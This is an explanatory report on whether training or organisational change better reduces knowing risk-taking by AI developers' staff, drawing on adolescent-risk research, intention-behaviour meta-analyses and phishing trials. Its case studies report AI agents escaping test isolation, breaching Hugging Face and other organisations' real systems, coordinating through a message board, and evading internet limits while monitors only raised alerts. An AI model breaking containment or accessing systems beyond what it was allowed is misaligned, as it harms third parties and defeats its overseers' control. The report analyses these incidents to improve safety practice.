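# Organisational change versus training as ways to reduce risk-taking by AI developers' staff

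## The question and where it comes from

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and release them for others to use. The safety of those models depends in large part on ordinary decisions by staff. Engineers decide how strictly to isolate a model during a test, managers decide whether to delay a launch for a late result, and reviewers decide whether to raise a doubt. Staff sometimes choose an option they know is risky.

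A company that wants its staff to take fewer risks has two broad options. It can teach them about the risks and try to change their attitudes, or it can change the situation in which they decide without trying to change what they know. The second option covers who is present, how the group reaches its decision and what the company rewards. Researchers have compared these approaches mostly among people outside AI, and an influential statement of the contrast comes from work on American teenagers.

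### Risk-taking, ignorance and slips

Staff take a safety-relevant risk when they choose to accept a known or suspected chance of harm that a safer available option would have avoided. To see what this covers, suppose a company wants to test whether a new model can break into computer systems. Its rules require the test to run in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. Three engineers, on separate occasions, each run the test with a live internet connection.

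- Anna joined last month. She believes that the standard setup has no connection, because nobody told her that it fetches software through a server that does. This is ignorance.
- Ben knows about the server and means to choose the closed setup. Two entries in a menu have similar names, and he clicks the wrong one. This is a slip.
- Chloe knows that the connection is open. She also knows that the closed setup would take two more days, and the launch is on Friday. She runs the test and reckons that it will probably be fine.

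Under the definition, only Chloe took a risk. A colleague who noticed the open connection and kept quiet in the review would also have taken one, as would someone who suspected a problem and avoided looking, since suspicion is enough. Chloe had a safer option "available" because she could have asked for a delay. If her manager had already ruled out a delay and ordered the test to go ahead, most of the risk-taking would have been the manager's.

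Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes similar distinctions and recommends different remedies for each category. In its terms, Anna made a mistake (she did the wrong thing believing it to be right), Ben made a slip, and Chloe committed a violation, which is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. HSE calls training the key to avoiding mistakes, but says it cannot eliminate slips, which better design can make rarer. For violations, it recommends designing out the opportunity, making detection more likely, keeping rules practical, involving the workforce in writing them, and explaining the reasons behind them, which is the only one of these measures that resembles training.

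Violations and risk-taking overlap but are not the same. *Understanding human failure*, a British construction industry guidance sheet in the Leadership and worker involvement toolkit, lists as a typical violation a worker who takes off his goggles to see better because he thinks the rule is unsafe. He breaks the rule but believes he is choosing the safer option. A reviewer who stays silent, on the other hand, may take a risk without breaking any rule. A count of broken rules is therefore only a rough measure of risk-taking.

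Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones. HSE warns that people often misread mistakes caused by poor training as violations. An outside evaluator who has only a log of the open connection cannot tell Anna's case from Chloe's, yet the two need different remedies. A course would probably have helped Anna, but Chloe already knew what it would have taught her.

### What each remedy takes for granted

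Knowledge and attitude training is meant to change what individuals know or believe about risk without changing their working situation. Those who rely on it assume that knowledge changes attitudes, attitudes change intentions, and intentions change behaviour. For a course to change Chloe's behaviour, she would have to learn something new about open connections, care more about them, resolve to use the closed setup, and then act on that resolution on Thursday afternoon.

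The theory of planned behaviour is a formal psychological model of the later links in the chain. It holds that people's intentions drive what they do, and that those intentions depend on attitudes, perceived social pressure and a sense of control. *Rethinking HIV-prevention for school-going young people based on current behaviour patterns* describes the theory as a promising way to predict sexual risk behaviour. It also cites studies in which intentions had no direct relation to what people did, and others in which social and environmental factors altered the link. These findings are a problem for the last step in the chain, from intention to action, which training influences least.

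An organisational intervention changes who takes part in a decision, how the group decides, or what the company rewards. It is based on the assumption that the situation shapes people's choices even when they know the risk. Deadlines, bonuses and colleagues' opinions affect what people stand to gain or lose from each option, and so influence what they choose. Chloe might have waited, without learning anything new, if the run had needed approval from an evaluator with no stake in the launch, or if her bonus had not depended on meeting Friday's deadline.

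The construction toolkit's list of typical causes of violations mostly fits this second picture. It includes time pressure, too few workers, missing equipment, peer pressure and the belief that nobody will notice. It also includes not understanding why a rule exists, which is a gap in knowledge. The list is practical guidance and does not estimate how much each cause contributes, so it cannot show which remedy to fund.

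Organisational change can also fail. The evaluator may approve everything, or engineers may move their tests to places where they don't need approval. The change may not help Anna at all if the evaluator shares her false belief about the server.

Some measures fit both categories. A workshop that teaches managers to invite objections looks like training, but if the managers then run their meetings differently, the way the group decides has changed. It makes sense to classify such a measure by what it changes when people make a decision, whatever the company calls it.

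### Steinberg's claim about teenagers

Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist at Temple University, set out the contrast in *Risk Taking in Adolescence* (2007), a review of why adolescents and young adults take more risks than younger or older people. He concluded that teaching aimed at knowledge, beliefs or attitudes had been "largely ineffective", and that changing the contexts in which adolescents take risks might work better than changing how they think about risk.

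Fifteen-year-olds reason about as well as adults and are no worse at perceiving risk or judging their own vulnerability, according to the full text of Steinberg's paper, reprinted in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Science on Adolescent Development*. Poor reasoning and a belief in their own invulnerability therefore cannot explain why teenagers take more risks than adults. Steinberg also wrote that lessons on drugs, reckless driving and unprotected sex typically improved young people's thinking about these things but seldom changed their behaviour. Reductions in harmful behaviour were more closely associated with changes in context, such as higher cigarette prices, enforcement of graduated driving licences and the distribution of condoms.

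Steinberg (2008), in *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-Taking*, also pointed out that more than 90% of American high-school students had received sex, drug and driver education, yet large proportions of them still had unsafe sex, binge drank, smoked and drove recklessly. This is weaker evidence than it looks because there is no comparison group, and Steinberg conceded that matters might have been even worse without the lessons. He also cited evaluations of the drug-education scheme D.A.R.E., abstinence education and driver training, all of which he classed as not working. These evaluations are stronger evidence, but they show more about those programmes than about what a better course could do.

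Steinberg was blunter in *How to Improve the Health of American Adolescents* (2015), where he wrote that even the best classroom programmes succeed mainly at changing knowledge, and called health education "an uphill battle against evolution and endocrinology". He wanted less money and effort spent on how adolescents think and more on limiting their opportunities to hurt themselves or others. In 2007 he had written that no research had examined whether anyone could speed up the growth of self-regulation, the capacity to hold back an impulse, but by 2015 he accepted evidence that some programmes to strengthen it may also deter risky behaviour. Practising self-regulation differs from being taught about danger, so this evidence doesn't weaken his case against lessons, but it does mean that he wasn't rejecting all training.

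Bryan, Gillman and Hansen (2016) published a reply, *Changing the context is important and necessary, but not sufficient*, which dealt only with sexual behaviour and accepted much of the argument. They supported later school starts, structured afternoon activities and free condoms, and they agreed that many schools use sex education with no evidence behind it. But they rejected the conclusion that schools should stop teaching it because many programmes fail. They argued that abandoning sex education would leave adolescents ill equipped to protect themselves, when tested programmes that teach the relevant skills already exist.

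Their reply also contains an argument that applies beyond schools. An afternoon programme removes the opportunity for risk only while it lasts, and sexual risk continues for years after people leave school. More generally, a change of context protects people only while they are in that context. At an AI developer, a rule that two people must approve each test covers only the tests that someone submits for approval, so an engineer who improvises one at midnight has only her own knowledge and habits to rely on.

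The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Steinberg recommended in 2015 that we stop relying *solely* on changing adolescents, and Bryan and colleagues wanted tested teaching alongside changes of context. They differ over how large an effect a good programme can add.

### Why the claim does not simply carry over

In 2008, Steinberg explained his findings by proposing that two brain systems mature on different timetables. A socio-emotional system, which handles rewards and social information, becomes much more active around puberty. A cognitive control system, which handles planning and restraint, strengthens slowly until the mid-twenties. In between, exciting situations and the presence of friends can overwhelm a teenager's restraint. This fits tests he and his colleagues had run on 935 people aged 10 to 30, in which sensitivity to reward peaked somewhere between 13 and 16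 and then fell, whereas impulse control and resistance to peers kept rising with age.

Nearly everyone who works at an AI developer is past that stage. Some staff in their early twenties may still be at the tail of it, but a theory of adolescent immaturity gives no reason to expect that lessons will fail with a 40-year-old head of engineering. On the matter of colleagues it even points the other way. In the driving-game experiment on which Steinberg relied, the presence of friends doubled risk-taking at an average age of 14, raised it by half at 20 and made no difference at 34. Someone who took the theory as a guide to adult staff would have to predict that peers hardly matter. (A video game with friends looking on is a long way from a launch meeting, and later experiments on peers and older observers complicate the picture.)

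The argument also has a logical gap. Steinberg was explaining a difference in risk-taking between age groups. If teenagers and adults know equally much about a risk, knowledge cannot explain that difference. It could still explain differences among adults, so a better-informed engineer might take fewer chances than a less-informed colleague.

The contexts also differ. Most of Steinberg's remedies work through price, law or access, such as more expensive cigarettes, stricter enforcement of alcohol laws and a higher driving age. Hardly any change who takes part in a decision, which is central to the organisational remedies considered here. Some changes of context also work better than others. In an essay that the Equal Justice Initiative reprints alongside Steinberg's paper, the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote that raising the driving age by a year or two has little effect on accidents.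 She wrote that a graduated system, in which new drivers gain skill and freedom together, does help. Her essay is journalism and contains no figures. If she is right, though, one of Steinberg's examples of a successful context owes part of its success to learning by practice.

The brain account is open to dispute. Steinberg described a fair amount of his 2008 article as "reasonable speculation", because researchers knew much more about changes in the adolescent brain than about how those changes affect behaviour. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* (Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite, 2017) challenged the idea of an imbalance between the two systems. It distinguished three forms of risky decision-making and argued that imbalance characterises only one of them, and perhaps only in some young people. If Romer and colleagues are right, teenagers and adults seem to differ less than Steinberg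 suggested, but that would not show that organisational change works on adults.

For companies, the findings from schools offer only the hypothesis that people can learn about a risk, accept what they have learned and keep taking the risk because their situation has not changed. Support for this hypothesis has to come from studies that measured the choices adults made in groups and organisations.

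### Effect sizes and safety climate

Studies of this kind often report their results as an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average):

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose 100 engineers each go through a simulated launch with 40 chances to skip a check. Fifty work under a new review procedure and skip 10 checks on average. The other fifty work as before and skip 12. If the standard deviation in each group is 4, the effect size is *d* = (12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average engineer under the new procedure skips fewer checks than about 69% of those working as before.

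The value of *d* depends on the standard deviation as much as on the difference. If the engineers had varied more, with a standard deviation of 10, the same difference of two checks would give a *d* of only 0.2. Nor does *d* measure how much the skipped checks matter. Two skipped checks in forty may be trivial, or one of them may be the check that would have caught the open connection.

It also matters what the researchers measured, because a *d* for knowledge and a *d* for behaviour are not directly comparable. If a course raises scores on a knowledge test by a *d* of 0.8, and each later step in the training chain changes by half as much as the step before, then attitudes shift by 0.4, intentions by 0.2 and behaviour by 0.1. These numbers are made up, but they show how a course can greatly improve test scores while barely changing behaviour.

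Many workplace studies ask staff about safety climate instead of measuring their knowledge or conduct. Safety climate is the shared perception of how much safety counts when it competes with speed or output, usually measured by questionnaire. An item might ask how far staff agree that "managers here would delay a launch for an unfinished check". Safety culture is the wider term for an organisation's lasting values and habits around safety, and climate is the part of it that a survey can measure. Climate can shift within weeks, for instance after a chief executive publicly postpones a release. A sign of culture is whether staff still expect such a postponement two years later, under a different chief executive. Both terms describe the organisation as a whole, so a company where most people give reassuring answers may still employ someone in Chloe's position, with a launch due on Friday.

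## Finding the risky decisions and their causes

To find cases like Chloe's, which a company-wide survey will miss, someone has to go through individual decisions and work out why people made them. A risk lead inside the company can do this, and so can an outside evaluator with access to logs, messages and staff.

### Where staff can trade safety for speed

Five kinds of decision recur at AI developers in which the slower option is usually the safer one:

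- Starting a training run or a test. Somebody decides whether to wait for a missing check or begin on time without it.
- Setting up a test environment. Engineers decide how strictly to isolate the model, which safeguards to leave on, and whether to try out the isolation themselves or take a contractor's word for it.
- Answering an alert. The person on duty can stop the run, investigate while it continues, or dismiss the alert as one more false alarm.
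- Signing off a launch. Managers decide whether a late or ambiguous test result justifies a delay.
- Reporting a concern. Anyone who notices a problem decides whether to raise it, and whether to persist after a first brush-off.

The first four leave traces, such as approvals, settings and timestamps. Silence usually leaves none, so an investigator has to ask people what they noticed and did not mention.

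### Choosing the cases

It is hard to identify the causes of risky decisions by studying only the ones that ended badly. Suppose a developer set up 40 test environments last year, 10 of them in the week before a launch, and an audit finds weak isolation in seven, four from launch weeks and three from ordinary weeks. Someone who studied only those seven might conclude that deadlines hardly mattered. But across all 40, the rate of weak isolation is 40% in launch weeks (4 of 10) and 10% in the others (3 of 30).

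These numbers are invented, and even real ones like them would be grounds only for suspicion. If timing made no difference, four or more of the seven would still fall in launch weeks about one time in twenty by chance. Tests before a launch may also be harder to isolate than routine ones. But the comparison takes little effort, and it also makes the investigator look at choices that happened to do no harm. Those are worth examining because Chloe made the same choice whether or not the model ever used the open connection.

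### Four questions about each case

The investigator first checks that a safer option was available, since the definition of risk-taking requires one. Four questions then separate the possible causes.

Records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as messages, tickets and risk assessments, are the best evidence of whether the people involved knew about or suspected the danger. Interviews are less reliable, because if the company punishes violations more heavily than mistakes, Chloe has a good reason to claim she made the same mistake as Anna. Investigators can also ask engineers who do the same job, but had no part in the case, what they believe about the setup. If most of them also think it has no internet connection, Anna's story is plausible.

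Staff who have a written right to stop a launch may still be unable to object if they expect to suffer for using it. Asking who last delayed a launch over a doubt, and what happened to that person afterwards, is more informative than checking whether the right exists.

The investigator lists everyone who took part in the decision and what each stood to gain from going ahead. It also helps to list anyone absent who knew something relevant.

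Explaining a risky decision includes finding out what the timetable and pay rewarded. This means measuring how much the person making the decision stood to lose by choosing the safer option. An engineer may lose a bonus that depends on finishing by Friday, even if a two-day delay would be trivial for the company.

The answers point to different remedies:

| What the investigator finds | Remedy it points to |
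|---|---|
| The person did not suspect the danger, and colleagues in the same job share the false belief | Training, or clearer documentation |
| The person had doubts and was free to raise them, but did not know how or with whom | Training |
| The person knew of the danger but badly underestimated it, even with no deadline near | Training, preferably using real cases |
| Someone else in the company knew, but the warning never reached the person deciding | Organisational change: who takes part in the decision |
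| The person had doubts but kept quiet because objecting looked costly | Organisational change: how the group decides |
| Everyone present stood to gain from going ahead | Organisational change: add someone with no stake in the launch |
| The safer option would have cost the person a deadline, a bonus or shares | Organisational change: timetable and rewards |
| The person meant to choose the safer option and slipped, or an automatic control failed | Neither: better design or engineering |

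Many cases fit several rows, but two questions can help to sort them. The first is whether the person would have decided differently if, the day before, a colleague had told them everything a course could teach about the danger. Anna would have closed the connection, but Chloe would have carried on. The second is whether they would have decided differently without new information if the launch had been a month away. Chloe would probably have waited, but Anna would still have left the connection open.

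The cause of the ignorance also matters. Perhaps nobody told Anna about the server because her team cancelled her induction to meet the previous launch date. Training would help her, but the next recruit will be in the same position unless somebody protects the time for inductions.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were operating "under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

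Someone chose to reduce those safeguards. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that OpenAI said they were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. An obvious reason for such a choice is that a company that wants to know the most a model can do has to switch off the filters that would make it refuse. This reason applies less well to detection, because a monitor that only shows staff what the model is doing need not spoil the measurement. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* finds that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, which suggests that a safer option was available, at least in principle.

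The staff who left the guardrails off may have taken a risk or made a mistake, and the facts above are consistent with either. They made a mistake if they had no reason to doubt the isolation, but they took a risk if someone proposed keeping detection on and the team refused because it would take another week. To tell which happened, an evaluator would need the approval for the test, any risk assessment that went with it, and the messages between the people who set it up.

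Mishandled early warnings are harder to diagnose because they can have several causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from the company's own account, that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. If staff missed a sign, the remedy might be training or better monitoring. If they saw it and did not act, they may have accepted a risk, or may have thought that someone else was dealing with it.

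There was plenty of time for either to happen. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the breach to more than two months before it. Some staff reportedly knew about a message board that the agents were using, but apparently did not flag it to the executives responsible for security. OpenAI replied that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier, but this does not explain why staff did not flag the board. They may have thought it harmless, had no obvious person to tell, or not wanted to interrupt the work. Each explanation belongs in a different row of the table.

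By the time of the attack, ignorance seems to have played a large part. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed events from a talk that OpenAI gave at Black Hat, a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked for its Hugging Face credentials to be revoked, learned that they already had been, and only then discovered that it was responsible for the attack. People can't knowingly tolerate an attack if they don't know their own agents are carrying it out, so it is more useful to ask why nobody had connected the earlier signs.

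Outside reviewers had little chance to answer it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together. The weeks in which staff missed or passed over the earlier signs mostly fall outside that period, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of those decisions.

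OpenAI's plan of action has four main headings: the security of its research infrastructure, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, model alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend), and more centralised incident response. The first three are mostly engineering. The fourth is an organisational change because it affects who hears about a warning and who decides what to do. No heading mentions staff training, deadlines or pay. Leaving these out may be right if none of them contributed, but a company can only know that after asking why the people who saw something did not act on it.

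### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, in each case, a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside firm's test environment, and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

The open connection looks more like Anna's case than Chloe's. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left internet access on, and that the model mistook the real systems it encountered for part of the exercise. On that account, the people who set up the tests made a mistake. A course on test environments might have helped, and so might a rule that a named person must try to reach the internet from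 inside the environment before every test. The rule would work even if both companies held the same false belief. Someone may still have had doubts and skipped a check to save time, since the word "misunderstanding" doesn't rule that out.

Gioino reported that the models ran without the safety monitoring and automatic filters that Anthropic applies to its public versions. This may also have been deliberate, and the company may again have had a good reason to remove the filters but a weaker one to remove the monitoring. According to Gioino, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that running models with safeguards off may have contributed to recent incidents, but he did not name any.

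The earliest incident took place in April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing its transcripts until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped. The evidence was in Anthropic's records for about three months before that. If nobody had the job of reading transcripts, there was a gap in how the company organised the work, but if someone suspected trouble and preferred not to look, that person took a risk. An evaluator could start by asking who was supposed to read the transcripts, how many they read, and what else they had to finish that month.

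Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day staff detected possible internet access. This quick response is some evidence that people had not acted earlier because they lacked information. The evidence is confounded, though, because OpenAI had disclosed a serious escape two days before. A pause that might have looked like an overreaction in April was easy to justify after that disclosure.

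### The September run at OpenAI

OpenAI strengthened its security after the July breach, but in September a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model off automatically, but it only alerted staff. The Israeli newspaper Globes and Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) both report this detail in their accounts of an essay by David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team.

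The failure of the automatic stop was a technical fault that neither training nor a change in who attends meetings would have repaired. But people also made at least two related decisions. Somebody approved a run that relied on the stop, possibly without testing it first, and somebody later received the alert and had to decide how to respond.

The accounts of the essay don't include what that second person did, which is the more revealing part. If an engineer sees the alert at 2 a.m. and assumes that the system has already stopped the model, she has made a mistake, and a drill in which the automatic stop fails would prepare her for the next alert. If she sees that the model is still running and lets it continue because a restart would set the team back a week, she has taken a risk. If she wants to stop the run but needs approval from a manager who is asleep, the company has given the alert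 to someone who cannot act on it. The time between the alert and the first human action would help to distinguish these cases, as would a record of who had permission to stop the run.

### David Robinson's account

Robinson published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it assesses and manages risks from advanced models.

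He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. He said this experience was newly needed because current systems were much more dangerous than those of even six months earlier. He wanted AI companies to use these fields' expertise and to work with layers of redundancy and slow planning, so that one human error could not lead to disaster. He also called for new science to ensure that more capable models choose safely when nobody is watching.

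Robinson's essay contains two diagnoses. The first is that AI companies lack knowledge. He wrote of this kind of safety work that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). The second is that the pace of work leaves too little time for change. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices at a company that sprints from one launch to the next. According to Globes, he and they were so busy with launches that they had almost no time to consider far-reaching changes, let alone make them. He concluded that OpenAI and its rivals needed stronger outside pressure.

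If he is right about both problems, a course in aviation safety would help with the first but not the second, because people who already struggle to find time for a change they want will also struggle to apply what they learn. Hiring someone from aviation would bring in knowledge and also change who takes part in decisions. But it would do little to reduce risk-taking if the new colleague wrote guidelines and never attended a launch review.

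Part of the argument is about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Robinson thinks that this trial and error makes occasional failures almost certain. In the discussion that thezvi reprints, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but that some releases have flaws the company already knows about, and these speed up shipping without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed with Brundage's regret about iterative deployment and called it a massive success. Releasing a system with a known flaw comes close to the definition of risk-taking, provided that the company could realistically have fixed the flaw first. An evaluator can look for such releases by comparing the list of known problems at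 sign-off with the reasons recorded for going ahead.

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure. It said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, as Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* reported. The statements quoted in the press did not address his remark about aviation and nuclear staff, but Joshua Achiam of OpenAI responded to the broader point. He called it "substantial and correct" that professional safety engineering from other fields had not taken hold enough in AI safety. He also said that practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

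Achiam's agreement gives Robinson's remark some support, because Achiam had not resigned and had less reason to justify leaving. But Robinson was describing his own experience, and a person can work at a large company for years without meeting everyone relevant. OpenAI could easily check his remark by counting how many of the people who approve tests and launches have worked in a field where safety failures kill people. The count would not show whether such people take fewer risks at an AI developer.

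### The Movchan survey

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a commercial agency, published a survey about silence among AI workers. It found that 82% had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, as Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported. More than half (54%) said it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. (Equity here means shares in the employer, which staff often earn, or "vest", over several years.)

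Taken at face value, these answers favour organisational change over training. The respondents already had a concern without needing a course to prompt it, and the reasons they gave were about the consequences of raising it. If the two percentages refer only to those who had stayed quiet, fear of blacklisting affected about 34% of all respondents (0.82 × 0.42) and fear for equity about 33%.

But the survey is too weak to base a policy on its 82% figure. A commercial agency has an interest in a striking headline. To generalise from the figure, a reader would need to know how many people answered, how Movchan recruited them, and how many of them work for companies that train large models. "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping sites. If the survey reached people through posts about AI safety, those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

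Even if the sample was good, the wording makes the 82% figure hard to interpret. It covers doubts about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it includes both someone who doubted a sales claim about a product's accuracy and someone who doubted the isolation of a dangerous test. It also appears to cover a whole career, so an engineer who spoke up in 199 meetings and kept quiet in one would be counted.

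The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) takes more care over who answers its survey on raising concerns, which it has opened to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents remain anonymous, but AIWI recruits them through channels meant to confirm that they work at one of these companies. It has also promised not to rank employers, so that respondents can't help or hurt their own company by slanting their answers.

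A developer that wants to find out why its staff don't raise safety concerns needs a narrower question than Movchan's. It could ask, "In the past month, did you have a safety concern about a test or a launch that you did not raise?" Those who say yes can choose among reasons that match the table, such as not knowing whom to tell, expecting to be ignored, or fearing for their job. Someone outside the management line should collect the answers. Staff at OpenAI may have particular reason to be wary, because the company recently dismissed three safety researchers for what Mint described as policy violations involving sensitive information. This does not show that OpenAI punished dissent, but colleagues who suspect it did may also keep quiet in the survey.

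## What training changes and what it leaves alone

An investigator who traces a risky decision to a false belief has good reason to recommend training, but correcting the belief may not change people's decisions much. The change has to carry through to attitudes and then intentions before it affects behaviour. Psychologists have measured how much of a change carries through these later steps, mostly in experiments on exercise, diet and other health habits. Workplace trials measure more varied outcomes, from clicks on fake emails to deaths after surgery, and few of them isolate the risks that people took knowingly.

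### From intention to behaviour

People who intend to exercise tend to exercise more than people who don't, but that could be because people who already exercise intend to continue. To find out whether strengthening an intention changes behaviour, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, looked for experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, and that then compared what the two groups did.

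They found 47. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by a *d* of 0.66 and changed behaviour by a *d* of 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did better in practice than only about 64% of it. (With no effect at all, both figures would be 50%.)

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a review of the field, reports three later meta-analyses of the same kind. Rhodes and Dickau covered exercise, McDermott and colleagues covered exercise and diet, and Sheeran and colleagues pooled interventions that had changed attitudes. The last column of the table below shows the change in behaviour divided by the change in intention.

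| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Intention (*d*) | Behaviour (*d*) | Behaviour ÷ intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 33% |
| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 64% |
| Sheeran and colleagues, 2016 | 87 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 79% |

In the 87 interventions that Sheeran and colleagues pooled, attitudes changed by 0.47 and intentions by almost exactly as much, but behaviour changed less.

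These averages overstate what an ordinary course achieves, because the reviews included only experiments that had succeeded in changing attitudes or intentions. Another meta-analysis, led by Steinmetz, covered 70 interventions that aimed to change them, and found average changes of 0.24 in attitudes and 0.34 in intentions. If behaviour changed 55% as much as intentions, as in Webb and Sheeran's experiments, it would change by about 0.19, which is small.

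Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which treatments barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Some of the effect on behaviour must therefore come from something other than changed intentions, perhaps from people gaining confidence that they can do what the treatment asks. Also, many of the treatments weren't lessons. Some used social pressure or changed people's surroundings, and the only technique that produced a large change in intentions was offering incentives. An employer that used these techniques would be changing the situation as well as teaching, so 0.36 doesn't estimate the effect of teaching alone.

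### Why a good intention may not last until Thursday

Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention had smaller effects on behaviour when people had little control over the behaviour, when circumstances encouraged habit, and when researchers followed people for more than about 11 weeks. Effects were also smaller for behaviour that risks health than for behaviour that promotes it. Conner and Norman link this difference to a theory that many risky acts are reactions to a social situation, whereas people are more likely to plan healthy ones.

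Chloe, who knew that her connection was open, meets most of these conditions. She doesn't control the launch date. If she has used the quick setup 50 times without trouble, she probably reaches for it out of habit. Her colleagues are all working towards Friday. Suppose she leaves a course on Monday determined to use the closed setup. By Thursday she has another goal that conflicts with it. In studies of exercise that Conner and Norman cite, conflict between goals weakened the link between intention and action in six of nine tests.

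Intentions also have to last. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. A course that produces strong intentions may therefore achieve little if the following week's work weakens them.

A course on a safe practice may also try to change the wrong attitude. Psychologists distinguish judging that something is beneficial or harmful from feeling that it is pleasant or unpleasant. According to Conner and Norman, the feeling better predicts later changes in behaviour, and in one meta-analysis the judgement did not reliably predict them once researchers accounted for the feeling. Chloe already agrees that the closed setup is safer, but she finds it slow and irritating. A lecture on sandbox escapes won't change that, though making the setup quicker to use might.

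Nearly all of this evidence comes from people making choices about their own health. Unlike a health campaign, an employer can require engineers to use the closed setup and check that they do, but these measures go beyond training.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or handing over a password. Most people who click do so by mistake, as Anna did, rather than knowingly accepting a risk. Phishing should therefore be a relatively easy problem for training, which makes the results of a large trial at an American healthcare organisation all the more discouraging.

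*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation had randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked a fake link went straight to a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email containing the link. In the fifth group, the control, people who clicked saw only an error message.

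The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. After adjusting for differences between emails and other factors, the researchers estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The benefit varied widely between emails. In the control group, 3.4% of people fell for a fake login alert, compared with about 1% in the trained groups, but about 31% of the control group and between 30% and 32% of the trained groups fell for a fake change to the vacation policy.

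An average reduction of 1.7 points is worth even less when a single failure can let an attacker in. If an attacker emails 50 people who each independently have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. Training that cut each person's chance to 8.3% would lower it only to 98.7%. An AI developer has the same problem if one badly isolated test can do serious damage, because making each engineer slightly more careful still leaves a high chance that someone will make a mistake.

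Ho and colleagues also examined the compulsory annual security course. People who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were more than a year out of date. Nobody randomised when staff took the course, so this comparison is weaker than the main trial. Still, if the course helped and its lessons faded, people who had recently finished it should have clicked noticeably less often.

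The results were poor partly because few people took in the training pages. More than half of all visits lasted ten seconds or less, and staff completed only 24% of sessions. Among people who received interactive training, those who completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who didn't. Good training may work on people who engage with it, or careful people may be more likely to finish. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit.

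Earlier laboratory studies had more encouraging results. Volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, and their scores on security quizzes rose. In some studies those gains disappeared within four or five months, and in one within a month.

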